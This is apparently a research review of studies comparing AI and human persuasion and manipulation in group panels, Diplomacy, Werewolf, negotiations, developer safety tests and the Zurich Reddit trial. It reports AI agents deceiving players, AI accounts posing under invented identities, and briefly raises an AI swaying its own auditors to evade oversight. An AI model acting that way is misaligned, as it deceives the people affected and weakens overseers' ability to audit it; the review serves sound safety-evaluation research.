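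Only one of these experiments gave the AI a hostile goal. *Learning to Lie* (2025) put a malicious AI into a team of people playing a strategy game. The AI planned its attacks using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a model of how influence within the team changes over time. The attacks damaged the teams. This design comes closest to a manipulator's purpose, but an attacker built for one game is weak evidence about what a general-purpose chatbot could do by talking to a panel.

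### When AI makes up much of the group

A manipulator who controls several accounts could fill more than one place in a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 playing a game similar to Centola's naming game. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random, showed everyone the same abstract shape, and paid partners more the more similar their one-sentence descriptions were. The table gives the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

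| AI agents out of 24 | Share of the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.751 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.594 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents helped the group agree, and larger numbers made agreement harder. When agents were the majority, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. With three agents, players settled on descriptions of something like a sitting rabbit. With 18, they settled on lists of triangles and squares, and the remaining humans said they agreed less with the result. In the terms used for panels, the middle of the table looks like division and the bottom looks like capture, although no agent was trying to cause either.

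When a third of the players were AI and the researchers told those agents to stick to their own wording, final similarity fell by a further 9.6% and the agents had more influence over the ideas that survived. The gain in influence fits Moscovici's work on consistent minorities. The drop in similarity suggests that a stubborn bloc can divide a group even without winning it over.

These results rest on very few groups. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, exactly the numbers needed for a single group of 24 in each. The paper's tiny *p*-values therefore reflect differences between players, not between groups, and groups can differ for reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers repeated the one-third condition with a weaker model, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. They attribute this to the weaker model's inconsistent wording, but some of the difference could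 be ordinary variation between groups. The pattern in the table is best treated as a hypothesis to test with more groups.

Even if the pattern holds, it is hard to apply to a small panel. One AI on a panel of five is 20% of the group, which falls between the share that helped agreement and the share that harmed it. The players also cared only about matching each other. The comparison group contained no human bloc of the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether eight human friends with a shared way of talking would have caused the same disruption.

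### One person among several AIs

In the remaining experiments, each participant was the only human interacting with the AI. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people into a chat with three GPT-4o agents for four rounds. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two agreed. For the rest, one agent opposed it at first, and the other two changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. Everyone discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas are bears, and one matter of opinion. Lee and Lee's (2026) workshop paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result.

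On factual claims, people's answers moved furthest when all three agents opposed them. On matters of opinion, they moved about the same distance in all three versions. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who faced three opponents moved about 21 points on a 100-point scale, but because some moved in the opposite direction, the net shift away from their original view was only about 8 points. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable difference between the three versions on either kind of question.

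The participants' explanations suggest why. Some thought the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, concluded that they were working together, and held more firmly to their own views. Others dismissed the agents who agreed with them as yes-men and took the lone dissenter more seriously. A manipulator with several accounts would therefore need to make them sound independent.

Lee and Lee also summarise an earlier experiment in which 94 people discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several, while the content of the conversation stayed the same. People felt more pressure from several agents and moved further towards the agents' position, and the effect was strongest with three. Asch saw a similar jump when he went from one confederate to three. Because the experiment compared several AI agents only with a single one, it doesn't show how the influence of AI agents compares with that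 of people.

### Six human confederates and a recorded voice

The closest existing match to a confederate baseline is an experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. The researchers gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas of the kind in which one person might have to die to save several. On 12 of these, three groups heard an answer that most people reject, then gave their own, first aloud and then on a private form. One group of about 41 people heard the unpopular answer from six confederates on a video call, and two groups of similar size heard it from what they believed was an AI. A control group answered with no influence.

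| Source of the unpopular answers | Medium | Reasons given | Average distance score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six human confederates | Live video call | No | 1.12 | 56% |
| "AI" with reasons | Recorded synthetic voice | One or two sentences | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| "AI" without reasons | Recorded synthetic voice | No | 1.56 | 0.8% |

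The six people clearly had more effect than the AI that gave no reasons, by 0.42 (0.83 standard deviations). The study had too few participants to support Venerina and colleagues' conclusion that the AI with reasons was about as influential as the human majority. The humans led that AI by 0.11, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.19 to 0.40, so it could have been slightly more influential than the six people or nearly as weak as the AI that gave no reasons.

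The "AI" was a member of the research team playing recordings in a robotic voice. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to something they believe is a machine, and no language model had the chance to adapt its arguments. The conditions also differ in several ways at once. Participants saw six faces in one condition and heard a single voice in the others, and only the voice gave reasons. Without a condition in which one person gives reasons, or six AI voices give none, we can't tell whether the number of faces or voices, the medium or the arguments made the difference.

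The gap between spoken and private answers is more informative. People who had just heard six others often said one thing and wrote another, but people who had heard the AI almost never did, perhaps because people don't mind contradicting a machine out loud. For panels, this suggests that a secret ballot would remove much of the influence of a human majority but little of the influence of an AI that argues its case. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the conformity scores use the spoken or the written answers. Its description of the scoring is also confusing, because it takes the reference answers from the control group, which faced no pressure, but counts closeness to them as conformity.

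In any case, the results of six scripted confederates are little evidence of what one skilled person could do.

### The missing contest with experts

As of early December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no experiment comparing how well AI and expert humans sway or split a deliberating panel. The searches did not cover news or the wider web, so a company or government institute may have run one and described it elsewhere. In the closest work found, by Hackenburg and colleagues, experts persuaded one person at a time.

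Cost is probably a large part of why these experiments lack expert human comparisons. An AI facilitator can join hundreds of groups at once, while a champion debater can join only one. Researchers who study helpful facilitators also have little need for an expert comparison, because groups would realistically have no facilitator without their product. Tests of AI manipulation do need one, because the realistic alternative to an AI manipulator is a human manipulator. The best available evidence for that comparison comes from negotiation and from games in which one player secretly works against the rest.

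## Negotiation and hidden-role games

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which each player runs a European power and tries to control more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. Before every turn, players negotiate in private pairs, with no obligation to keep their promises, and then everyone moves at once. The powers start roughly equal, so players need allies to get ahead and need to notice when an ally is about to attack.

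In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and know who the other wolves are, while the villagers know only their own role. Each night the wolves remove one player. Each day everyone discusses who the wolves might be and votes someone out. The villagers win by getting rid of every wolf, and in the usual version the wolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

The daily vote in Werewolf is a panel verdict, and the wolves can control it by dividing the villagers. Suppose three wolves face six villagers, and the player with the most votes is eliminated. If the villagers give two votes to each of three suspects, the wolves can eliminate any villager they like by voting together. But five villagers who agree on a wolf have a majority of the nine votes and can eliminate that wolf. So the wolves have to cast suspicion on others and keep the villagers from uniting,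 without being noticed.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, was the first AI to play Diplomacy at a strong human level while negotiating in ordinary English. It used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, chose its own moves, and then wrote messages that fitted those moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports its results from 40 games in an online league for fast games. Its 82 opponents were league members rather than selected champions, and they weren't told that they were playing an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

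Cicero was also largely honest. Its messages reflected the moves it planned at the time, and it did not consider how a message might affect its relationships in later turns. It could therefore have won mainly because it planned better.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate persuasion from strategy. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them that a computer was playing. Each of the 24 games had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

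Before each round of negotiation, the humans entered the moves they were planning. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if another player suggested a different move and the person then made it. For Cicero, the researchers used the plans it had computed. Software compared the plans, messages and final moves, and about 81% of the successes it flagged in a test sample were genuine.

| Who tried to persuade | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
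|---|---|---|
| Humans | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Humans succeeded in persuading each other about twice as often as Cicero succeeded in persuading them. Distrust of machines may explain some of this gap, since by the end of a game people could usually tell which players were Cicero. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies and 7.1% of each other's, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. Cicero might have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody had warned the players.

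The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained them 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Most of Cicero's strength therefore seems to come from planning. But copies of Cicero were also the hardest players to persuade, so talking may have helped more against people.

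A win rate against experts therefore does not measure manipulative skill. An AI could beat strong players by calculating better, and a human champion could win through tactics without persuading anyone. A panel test could instead use the researchers' method of asking members privately, before the discussion, how they would vote, and then checking whose suggestions they adopt.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes another way to measure persuasion separately from winning. In its experiment, every other power starts hostile to Turkey, and the AI playing Turkey has one round of negotiation to improve those relationships. But the targets are also AI models, so the results can't show how people would respond.

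Communication seems to matter when humans play each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used an AI model to label eight tactics, such as building rapport and giving reasons, in games from a public website. Players who used each tactic more tended to gain more supply centres that game year, but the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.24). They may also arise because players who are doing well have more to talk about.

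### Separate games of Mafia

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games played entirely by GPT-4o with 28 played entirely by humans. Other researchers had recruited the human players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, so this is a lay baseline. GPT-4-Turbo was given the daytime discussions and votes, but not the players' roles, and guessed which two players were wolves. Kao and colleagues treated a wrong guess as a sign of good deception.

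The detector named at least one wolf correctly in 52.3% of the transcripts from AI games and 58.6% of those from human games. It named both wolves in 8.1% of the AI transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that AI deceives better than humans, and describe the result as consistent across the days of the game. But their own figures show that on the last day, the detector named at least one wolf more often in AI games than in human games.

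| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% of 35 | 46.4% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51.4% of 35 | 57.1% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 68.8% of 32 | 73.9% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78.0% of 9 | 62.5% of 8 |

Part of the overall gap of 6.4 percentage points comes from group size. Picking two of ten players at random will find at least one of two wolves 37.8% of the time. The human games were slightly smaller on average, which raises that chance to 40.3%. Subtracting these chance rates reduces the gap to 3.8 points.

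The 6.4-point gap could also be due to chance. If all the transcripts were independent, its 95% interval would run from roughly −8 to +20. The true uncertainty is larger, because the detector read the same game again after each day.

Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because the AI and human games had different villagers as well as different wolves. A detector identifies wolves by how they differ from the other players, so if AI villagers sound evasive, AI wolves will be hard to pick out even if they are poor liars. A typical AI game also contained about 29,500 words, while a typical human game contained about 430, at roughly six words per message. Finally, the AI could score well without fooling any human.

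Separately collected human games are a poor baseline for deception. They can show that human and AI transcripts differ, but a fair comparison in Werewolf would put human and AI wolves among the same kind of villagers and count how often the villagers vote them out.

Kao and colleagues also count everything a wolf says as a lie. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that this is a mistake, because a wolf may state facts and a villager may be wrong. They analysed 5,404 remarks from 150 Chinese-language games between AI models. The wolves used more words expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, but also more expressing uncertainty. Cui and colleagues had no human games for comparison, so they don't claim that this pattern is specific to AI.

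### Humans and AI at the same table

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a set of mixed Werewolf games. The researchers first gave AI models a 70-item questionnaire that scored them from 0 (they go along with others) to 100 (they try to persuade others). When the models played each other, the more compliant ones won 54% to 57% of their games and the more persuasive ones 40% to 51%. Wolves did best when compliant models played them, perhaps because a player who pushes hard attracts suspicion.

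This finding is uncertain. Every model scored between 86 and 95, so the "compliant" ones were compliant only relative to the others. The more persuasive group also included GPT-3.5, a very old model, and lack of ability could explain some of its losses.

The researchers then put one human into each of 20 games with seven AI models. They chose 12 of 20 volunteers by how long the volunteers took over the questionnaire and whether they scored at least 35, not by how well they played Werewolf. The human's side won 7 of 10 games when the human was on the villagers' side and 8 of 10 when the human was a wolf. In the 20 AI-only comparison games, the wolves had won 9.

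Eight wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate of about 44% to 97%. The human wolf also had an AI partner, so the wins can't be credited to the human alone. The players being deceived were AI models, but a test of AI manipulation needs human targets. The study still provides a hint that a forceful persuader, such as a champion debater, may be the wrong expert to recruit for a test in which the manipulator has to stay hidden.

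*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI, MaKTO, against 14 more practised players, each of whom had played at least 1,000 games of Werewolf. MaKTO had learned from 331 games that 17 expert players had annotated with their reasoning, and then from games against other models. In 20 nine-player games, MaKTO controlled every player on one side and humans played the other.

| Wolves | Villagers | Games the wolves won |
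|---|---|---|
| Three copies of MaKTO | Six humans | 7 of 10 |
| Three humans | Six copies of MaKTO | 5 of 10 |

The first row may be the closest thing to an AI capturing a panel of experienced people. But it doesn't show that MaKTO was the better manipulator, because the human wolves faced a different audience. Comparing the two would require a third set of games, with human wolves against human villagers. Ten games per row are also too few to rule out chance as the reason for a difference between seven wins and five.

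In another 30 games, Ye and colleagues mixed two to seven humans with several AI models. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games, while the humans averaged 54%, and it ranked fourth among all the players. When asked who was an AI, people correctly identified MaKTO 48.9% of the time and GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. A specially trained model can therefore compete with practised players without being easily recognised as an AI. It is less certain whether these were the best humans available. A thousand games show that a player is practised, but the highly practised canvassers were not the best persuaders in the one-to-one experiments.

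*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes an older experiment with a better design. In each game, either one AI or one human joined six other humans, so both faced the same kind of group. The AI and the human won about equally often. The researchers describe the people only as human players, so this is a lay baseline at best. Everyone also knew which player was the AI. Repeating the experiment with a current model and highly ranked players would come much closer to measuring the upper limit of human skill.

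### Trained negotiators

Negotiation researchers can easily recruit people with formal training. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate by text with MBA students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students earned course credit and feedback, and could win money in a lottery.

The main measure was each side's share of the "pie", the total value a deal creates beyond what both sides would get by walking away. If a seller could get $400,000 elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $500,000, the pie is $100,000. A price of $440,000 gives the seller 40% of it and the buyer 60%.

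Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate the price of a property with students 68 times, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and the students never negotiated this deal with each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-5's lead came from being the buyer.

A second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, and roles were assigned at random. This time the students had just been taught that kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the discussion and plan. The students took 53.8% over 40 sessions, a lead that could be due to chance. So people with relevant preparation were at least competitive with GPT-5 when the roles were balanced, although newer models might do better.

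Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals. That makes business students a much stronger baseline than crowd workers, but a class exercise doesn't show how well an experienced dealmaker would do with a month to prepare and a large commission at stake.

Like wins in Diplomacy, a model's share of the value in a negotiation is a poor measure of manipulation. When AI models negotiated with each other, AI judges marked about 34% of GPT-5.2's checked claims or messages as lies and about 11% of Grok 4's, yet Grok 4 was competitive. Models that lied more than their opponents got better deals on average, but the link was weak. Going from an equal rate of lying to the largest possible gap would add only about 3 percentage points to a model's share.

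Human negotiators may also seek less than they could get. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 humans with AI models in bargaining games with several players. Humans playing with humans and models playing with models achieved similar total gains, but the humans seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers and sellers consistently settled at the midpoint of the possible prices. The human participants in these studies are not an expert baseline, and people who settle for half are a poor proxy for someone trying to take control. Researchers who want to measure the upper limit of human performance would have to pay negotiators more for better results.

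Experienced negotiators seem willing to take part in experiments. *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes*, an episode in which the hosts of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise discuss their own research, describes simulated business deals with 120 of them. When only the buyer had AI help, buyers reportedly gained 48.2% more value than their counterparts, though a podcast is weak evidence for the size of that effect.

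All of these negotiators except the 216 people in the multi-player games faced a single counterpart or a simple two-sided deal. Good results in two-sided negotiations don't show that someone can build a majority or turn two allies against each other.

### How far games can stand in for panels

Werewolf games record votes, so researchers don't have to rate how persuasive a wolf was. But players win or lose as a team. *Game Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models play each other, has its models aim for team victory instead of survival because a villager may need to be voted out to expose a wolf. The number of votes against each player is a more individual measure of how well they avoid suspicion. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) uses this measure in games between AI models and 16 volunteers, 10 of whom had played Werewolf before.

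Experts are also easier to find in games than in most kinds of group discussion. *InMind* (2025) describes a study that recruited 73 experienced players of Avalon, another hidden-role game. *Beyond Survival* (2025) uses the choices of successful players in televised Werewolf games as the standard for AI models. This tests whether a model would make the same choices as a good player, not whether it can fool the same people. But researchers could use the public records of televised players and league members to recruit experts.

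The largest advantage of these games may be ethical. Setting the members of a real committee against each other could damage their working relationships, and they might object strongly when they found out. Werewolf players have agreed to be deceived and divided, and they don't leave with false beliefs about real subjects such as vaccines. Researchers can therefore tell a skilled human or an AI to try as hard as possible to split the group.

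That agreement also makes the setting unusual, because players expect lies. This could make them harder to manipulate than a trusting committee, but they still don't seem to be good at recognising lies. In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, recipients spotted five of the 45 deliberate lies that people told each other, and suspected another 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. A panel that audits an AI system for signs of deception may be more like a table of Werewolf players than a jury, because it has reason to be suspicious from the start.

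A harder problem is that groups in these games judge different things from a panel that assesses a policy or a safety report. The panel can check claims against documents and outside knowledge. Diplomacy has no correct verdict, while the correct verdict in Werewolf concerns the players' own secret roles, and most of the evidence is how they talk and vote. AI's lead over the debaters in one-to-one chats seems to have come largely from making many factual claims. Werewolf gives players few facts to cite, so it could understate what an AI can do as an open advocate. A top Werewolf player might be an excellent baseline for a hidden saboteur but a mediocre one for someone who has to argue a case.

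## Developers' safety tests and evidence outside the laboratory

AI developers also test their models for manipulation, but they tend to use cheaper comparisons than champion debaters or practised Werewolf players. Most compare a new model with fixed reading material or an older model, and some use no human participants. The choice of comparison matters because a company may rely on the result when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

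### A chatbot against information cards

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each experiment covered one country and one subject: public policy, investing or health supplements. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, either chatted with the AI for at least five turns or turned over six information cards, and then gave their view again. The AI always had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

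One outcome was whether the AI or the cards strengthened the belief of a person who started out neutral or already on the persuader's side. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

| Subject | Strengthened by cards | By AI told to manipulate | By AI given only a goal | Odds ratio, AI told to manipulate (95% interval) | Odds ratio, AI given only a goal (95% interval) |
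|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 55% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 42% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 50% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In the finance experiments, the AI told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and failed with 328, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. For the cards they were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 0.96/0.20, or about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The outcome was nearly three times as common with the AI (49% of people) as with the cards (17%), not 4.8 times.

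The AI had its lowest odds ratios in health, where the version told to manipulate did no better than the cards and the version given only a goal did worse. But the version told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%) or policy (56%). Its odds ratio in health was low because the cards worked so well there.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were more effective because they looked like reviews from a focus group, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes or waking up with a clear head. The finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results, which people may have found less appealing. If the health cards had been only as effective as the policy cards, the same AI results would have produced an odds ratio of about 1.6 instead of 1.04, and the conclusion would have been that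 the AI was clearly better than reading the cards, rather than no better.

This doesn't show that the AI was good at persuading people about health. People may change their minds easily about a supplement they have only just heard of, whatever they read. Participants also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, and the researchers think its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information they had supplied. The experiments would have needed a group that read nothing relevant to show whether the cards were persuasive or opinions on the subject were easy to change.

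Using even unremarkable cards as a baseline also understates an AI's effect. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of 19 models in which conversations moved people about 10 points and were 41% to 52% more effective than fixed messages. The fixed messages therefore moved people roughly 7 points. A test that used them as its baseline would have measured an AI effect of about 3 points instead of 10.

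In the policy experiments, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the AI's messages when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not, but the AI was about equally persuasive in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with slightly less success, and attacks on an out-group with slightly more. These correlations don't establish that the tactics caused the differences, and the judge's labels matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The results are still a reason to measure tactics and success separately for human manipulators too, since an expert who never uses guilt or fear might be more effective than one who does.

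Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a panel test in one country may be weak evidence about panels elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design "only partially addresses concerns about potential manipulation of groups". The cards would be a particularly poor baseline for a panel, because they can't respond to an objection or use one member's agreement to influence another.

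### How developers decide that a model is too manipulative

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

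People with bad intentions can already hire or imitate advertising agencies, lobbyists, fraudsters and others. Experiments that compare an AI with information cards can show that the AI changes minds more than some reading does, but they can't show that it adds to the harm such people could already do. A skilled human baseline would come closer to the comparison that Google calls for in its footnote. Yet according to Google DeepMind (2026), the card experiments are the foundation for how the company tests its models for manipulation.

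Google sets its thresholds against a baseline without generative AI, but it can take existing models into account when deciding whether to release a new one. If a model has reached a threshold, the company may also consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more would add little risk.

The threshold also covers only misuse, which is harm caused by people who use the model. An AI that tried to sway its own auditors would come under the framework's section on misalignment. The level in that section concerns whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Persuading a panel could be one way to evade oversight, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion. Google describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects it to change.

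Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK in which Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came near the level that would trigger an alert. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

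Finding no significant difference from an older model is weak evidence that a new model is no more persuasive. With 200 people per model and about half persuaded, a gap of nearly 10 percentage points could be due to chance. Five successive models could each gain 4 points, for a total of 20, without any single comparison showing a significant difference. The comparison with cards helps detect this gradual increase as long as Google keeps the same cards.

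Results can also depend on which older model a developer uses for comparison. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog review of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), thezvi complains that Google compared its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. The review's clearest example concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rather than manipulation. But a developer could make a manipulation result look better in the same way. This would be harder if everyone used the same human baseline.

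xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test with no people in it. The company used MakeMeSay, a game designed by OpenAI in which one AI tries to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker can't say the word itself, and it loses if the other AI guesses the word or gets through 15 turns without saying it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion.

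That conclusion is hard to accept. xAI says it is worried about models that are superhuman at manipulating people, but the card has no human score for this game, though it gives them for all six of its biology and chemistry tests. Grok 4.20 was also one of the models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI out-persuaded champion debaters. A model can evidently be bad at getting a chatbot to say a particular word and still belong to a group that is very good at changing people's minds. Even for biology, xAI warns that the human scores probably understate what specialists can do. Persuasion tests that use lay persuaders have the same problem.

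OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to list persuasion as a category of severe risk, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead address it through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them. After that, a high persuasion score no longer triggered the framework's safeguards.

### Forum users as a human baseline

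Before that change, OpenAI compared its models with people using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Models wrote arguments of the kind that appear there, and contractors rated how persuasive they were. According to Linch, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human arguments. Anthropic also compared Claude 3 with human writers in 2024 and found them roughly equally persuasive.

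Forum users are an inexpensive baseline. They choose to argue in their spare time, so many probably have more practice than the average crowd worker. But they don't prepare for weeks or get paid for results, and their ability must vary widely. The 98th percentile of such a group is far below the best that humans can do. If the ranking included 10,000 people, 200 would be above that percentile, and a manipulator could try to recruit the best of them.

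Researchers from the University of Zurich then tested GPT-4o on the forum itself. They ran AI accounts without telling the people who replied to them, and measured how often the accounts changed someone's mind. According to Linch, the AI reached the 98th percentile of real users. On a bell curve, the 98th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the 78th, and Linch takes this gap as a sign that ordinary tests don't bring out everything a model can do.

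The two percentiles are not directly comparable. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments about other people's opinions, while the forum's users decided whether an argument had changed their own minds. An automated account may also have advantages unrelated to skill, such as answering within minutes at any hour. The AI's accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Most human users presumably didn't invent such identities, so lying may explain part of the gap between them and the AI.

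The trial was unethical because the forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some of them discussed painful subjects with people who didn't exist. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so the 98th-percentile result was never published in a paper. It should carry less weight than results from preregistered experiments that were reported in full.

Linch also thinks the trial was unethical, but argues that this makes it more realistic, because someone who uses AI to manipulate people for harmful ends will lie as well. That is a fair point, and it also applies to human experts, since testing one who has to follow an ethics board's rules will understate what an unscrupulous expert can do. A panel test would have to give the human and the AI the same permission to lie, and tell the panel beforehand that someone may deceive them.

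### Why there is so little AI persuasion to see

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, estimated with moderate uncertainty that current AI is between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This best guess rests more on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world than on experiments. The scale continues up to the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, and then to superhuman persuasion.

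Linch's guess covers much more than winning an argument, including the ability to attract attention, build relationships, shape what large numbers of people believe and invent new ideologies. An AI could be excellent in a ten-minute conversation and still deserve a low overall rank because it is mediocre at the rest. The estimate therefore doesn't contradict the laboratory results, and it is little evidence of how an AI would do in a panel discussion that has already started.

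Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, suggests this is because being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, unlike voters. Simon cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but modest, given that AI can produce arguments almost for free.

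The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this explanation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what effective Republican advertising should have produced. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted.

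OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A party can lose an election for reasons unrelated to its advertisements, and an AI-generated advertisement can't hold a conversation, which is where AI did best in the laboratory. The chatbots' 1.7% reply rate is hard to judge without knowing what share of voters answer texts from human volunteers. OpenAI's report covers only the influence operations that the company caught, and more skilful ones might have escaped notice.

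The best reply to the sceptics is that AI has had little impact because few people have listened to it, or used it in the way that works, so its small impact is almost no evidence about its skill. Suppose that everyone who answered the campaign's chatbot had moved by 12.9 points, the average effect of AI in the one-to-one experiments on political issues. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters answered, so the average shift across all of them would have been about 0.2 points. Even a chatbot as persuasive as the ones in the laboratory would therefore have had an effect too small to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four points.

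Despite its faults, the Zurich trial supports this reply. People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so the AI had no trouble getting their attention. It seems to have done very well in that setting outside the laboratory.

But the reply is only a partial defense of the laboratory results. Tadepalli points out that a canvasser has to get people to listen before trying to persuade them, and the experiments skip that step. Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for a study don't hold their beliefs very strongly and trust the AI by default. If so, the experiments would overstate what an AI can do even after someone has agreed to listen. The human persuaders in those experiments had the same willing audience, however, so this objection casts more doubt on the size of AI's effect than on its lead over people.

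Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether persuasion includes winning attention and trust. If it does, the field evidence suggests that AI is still unimpressive. If it means only what happens once someone is listening, the experiments are better evidence, and they favour AI.

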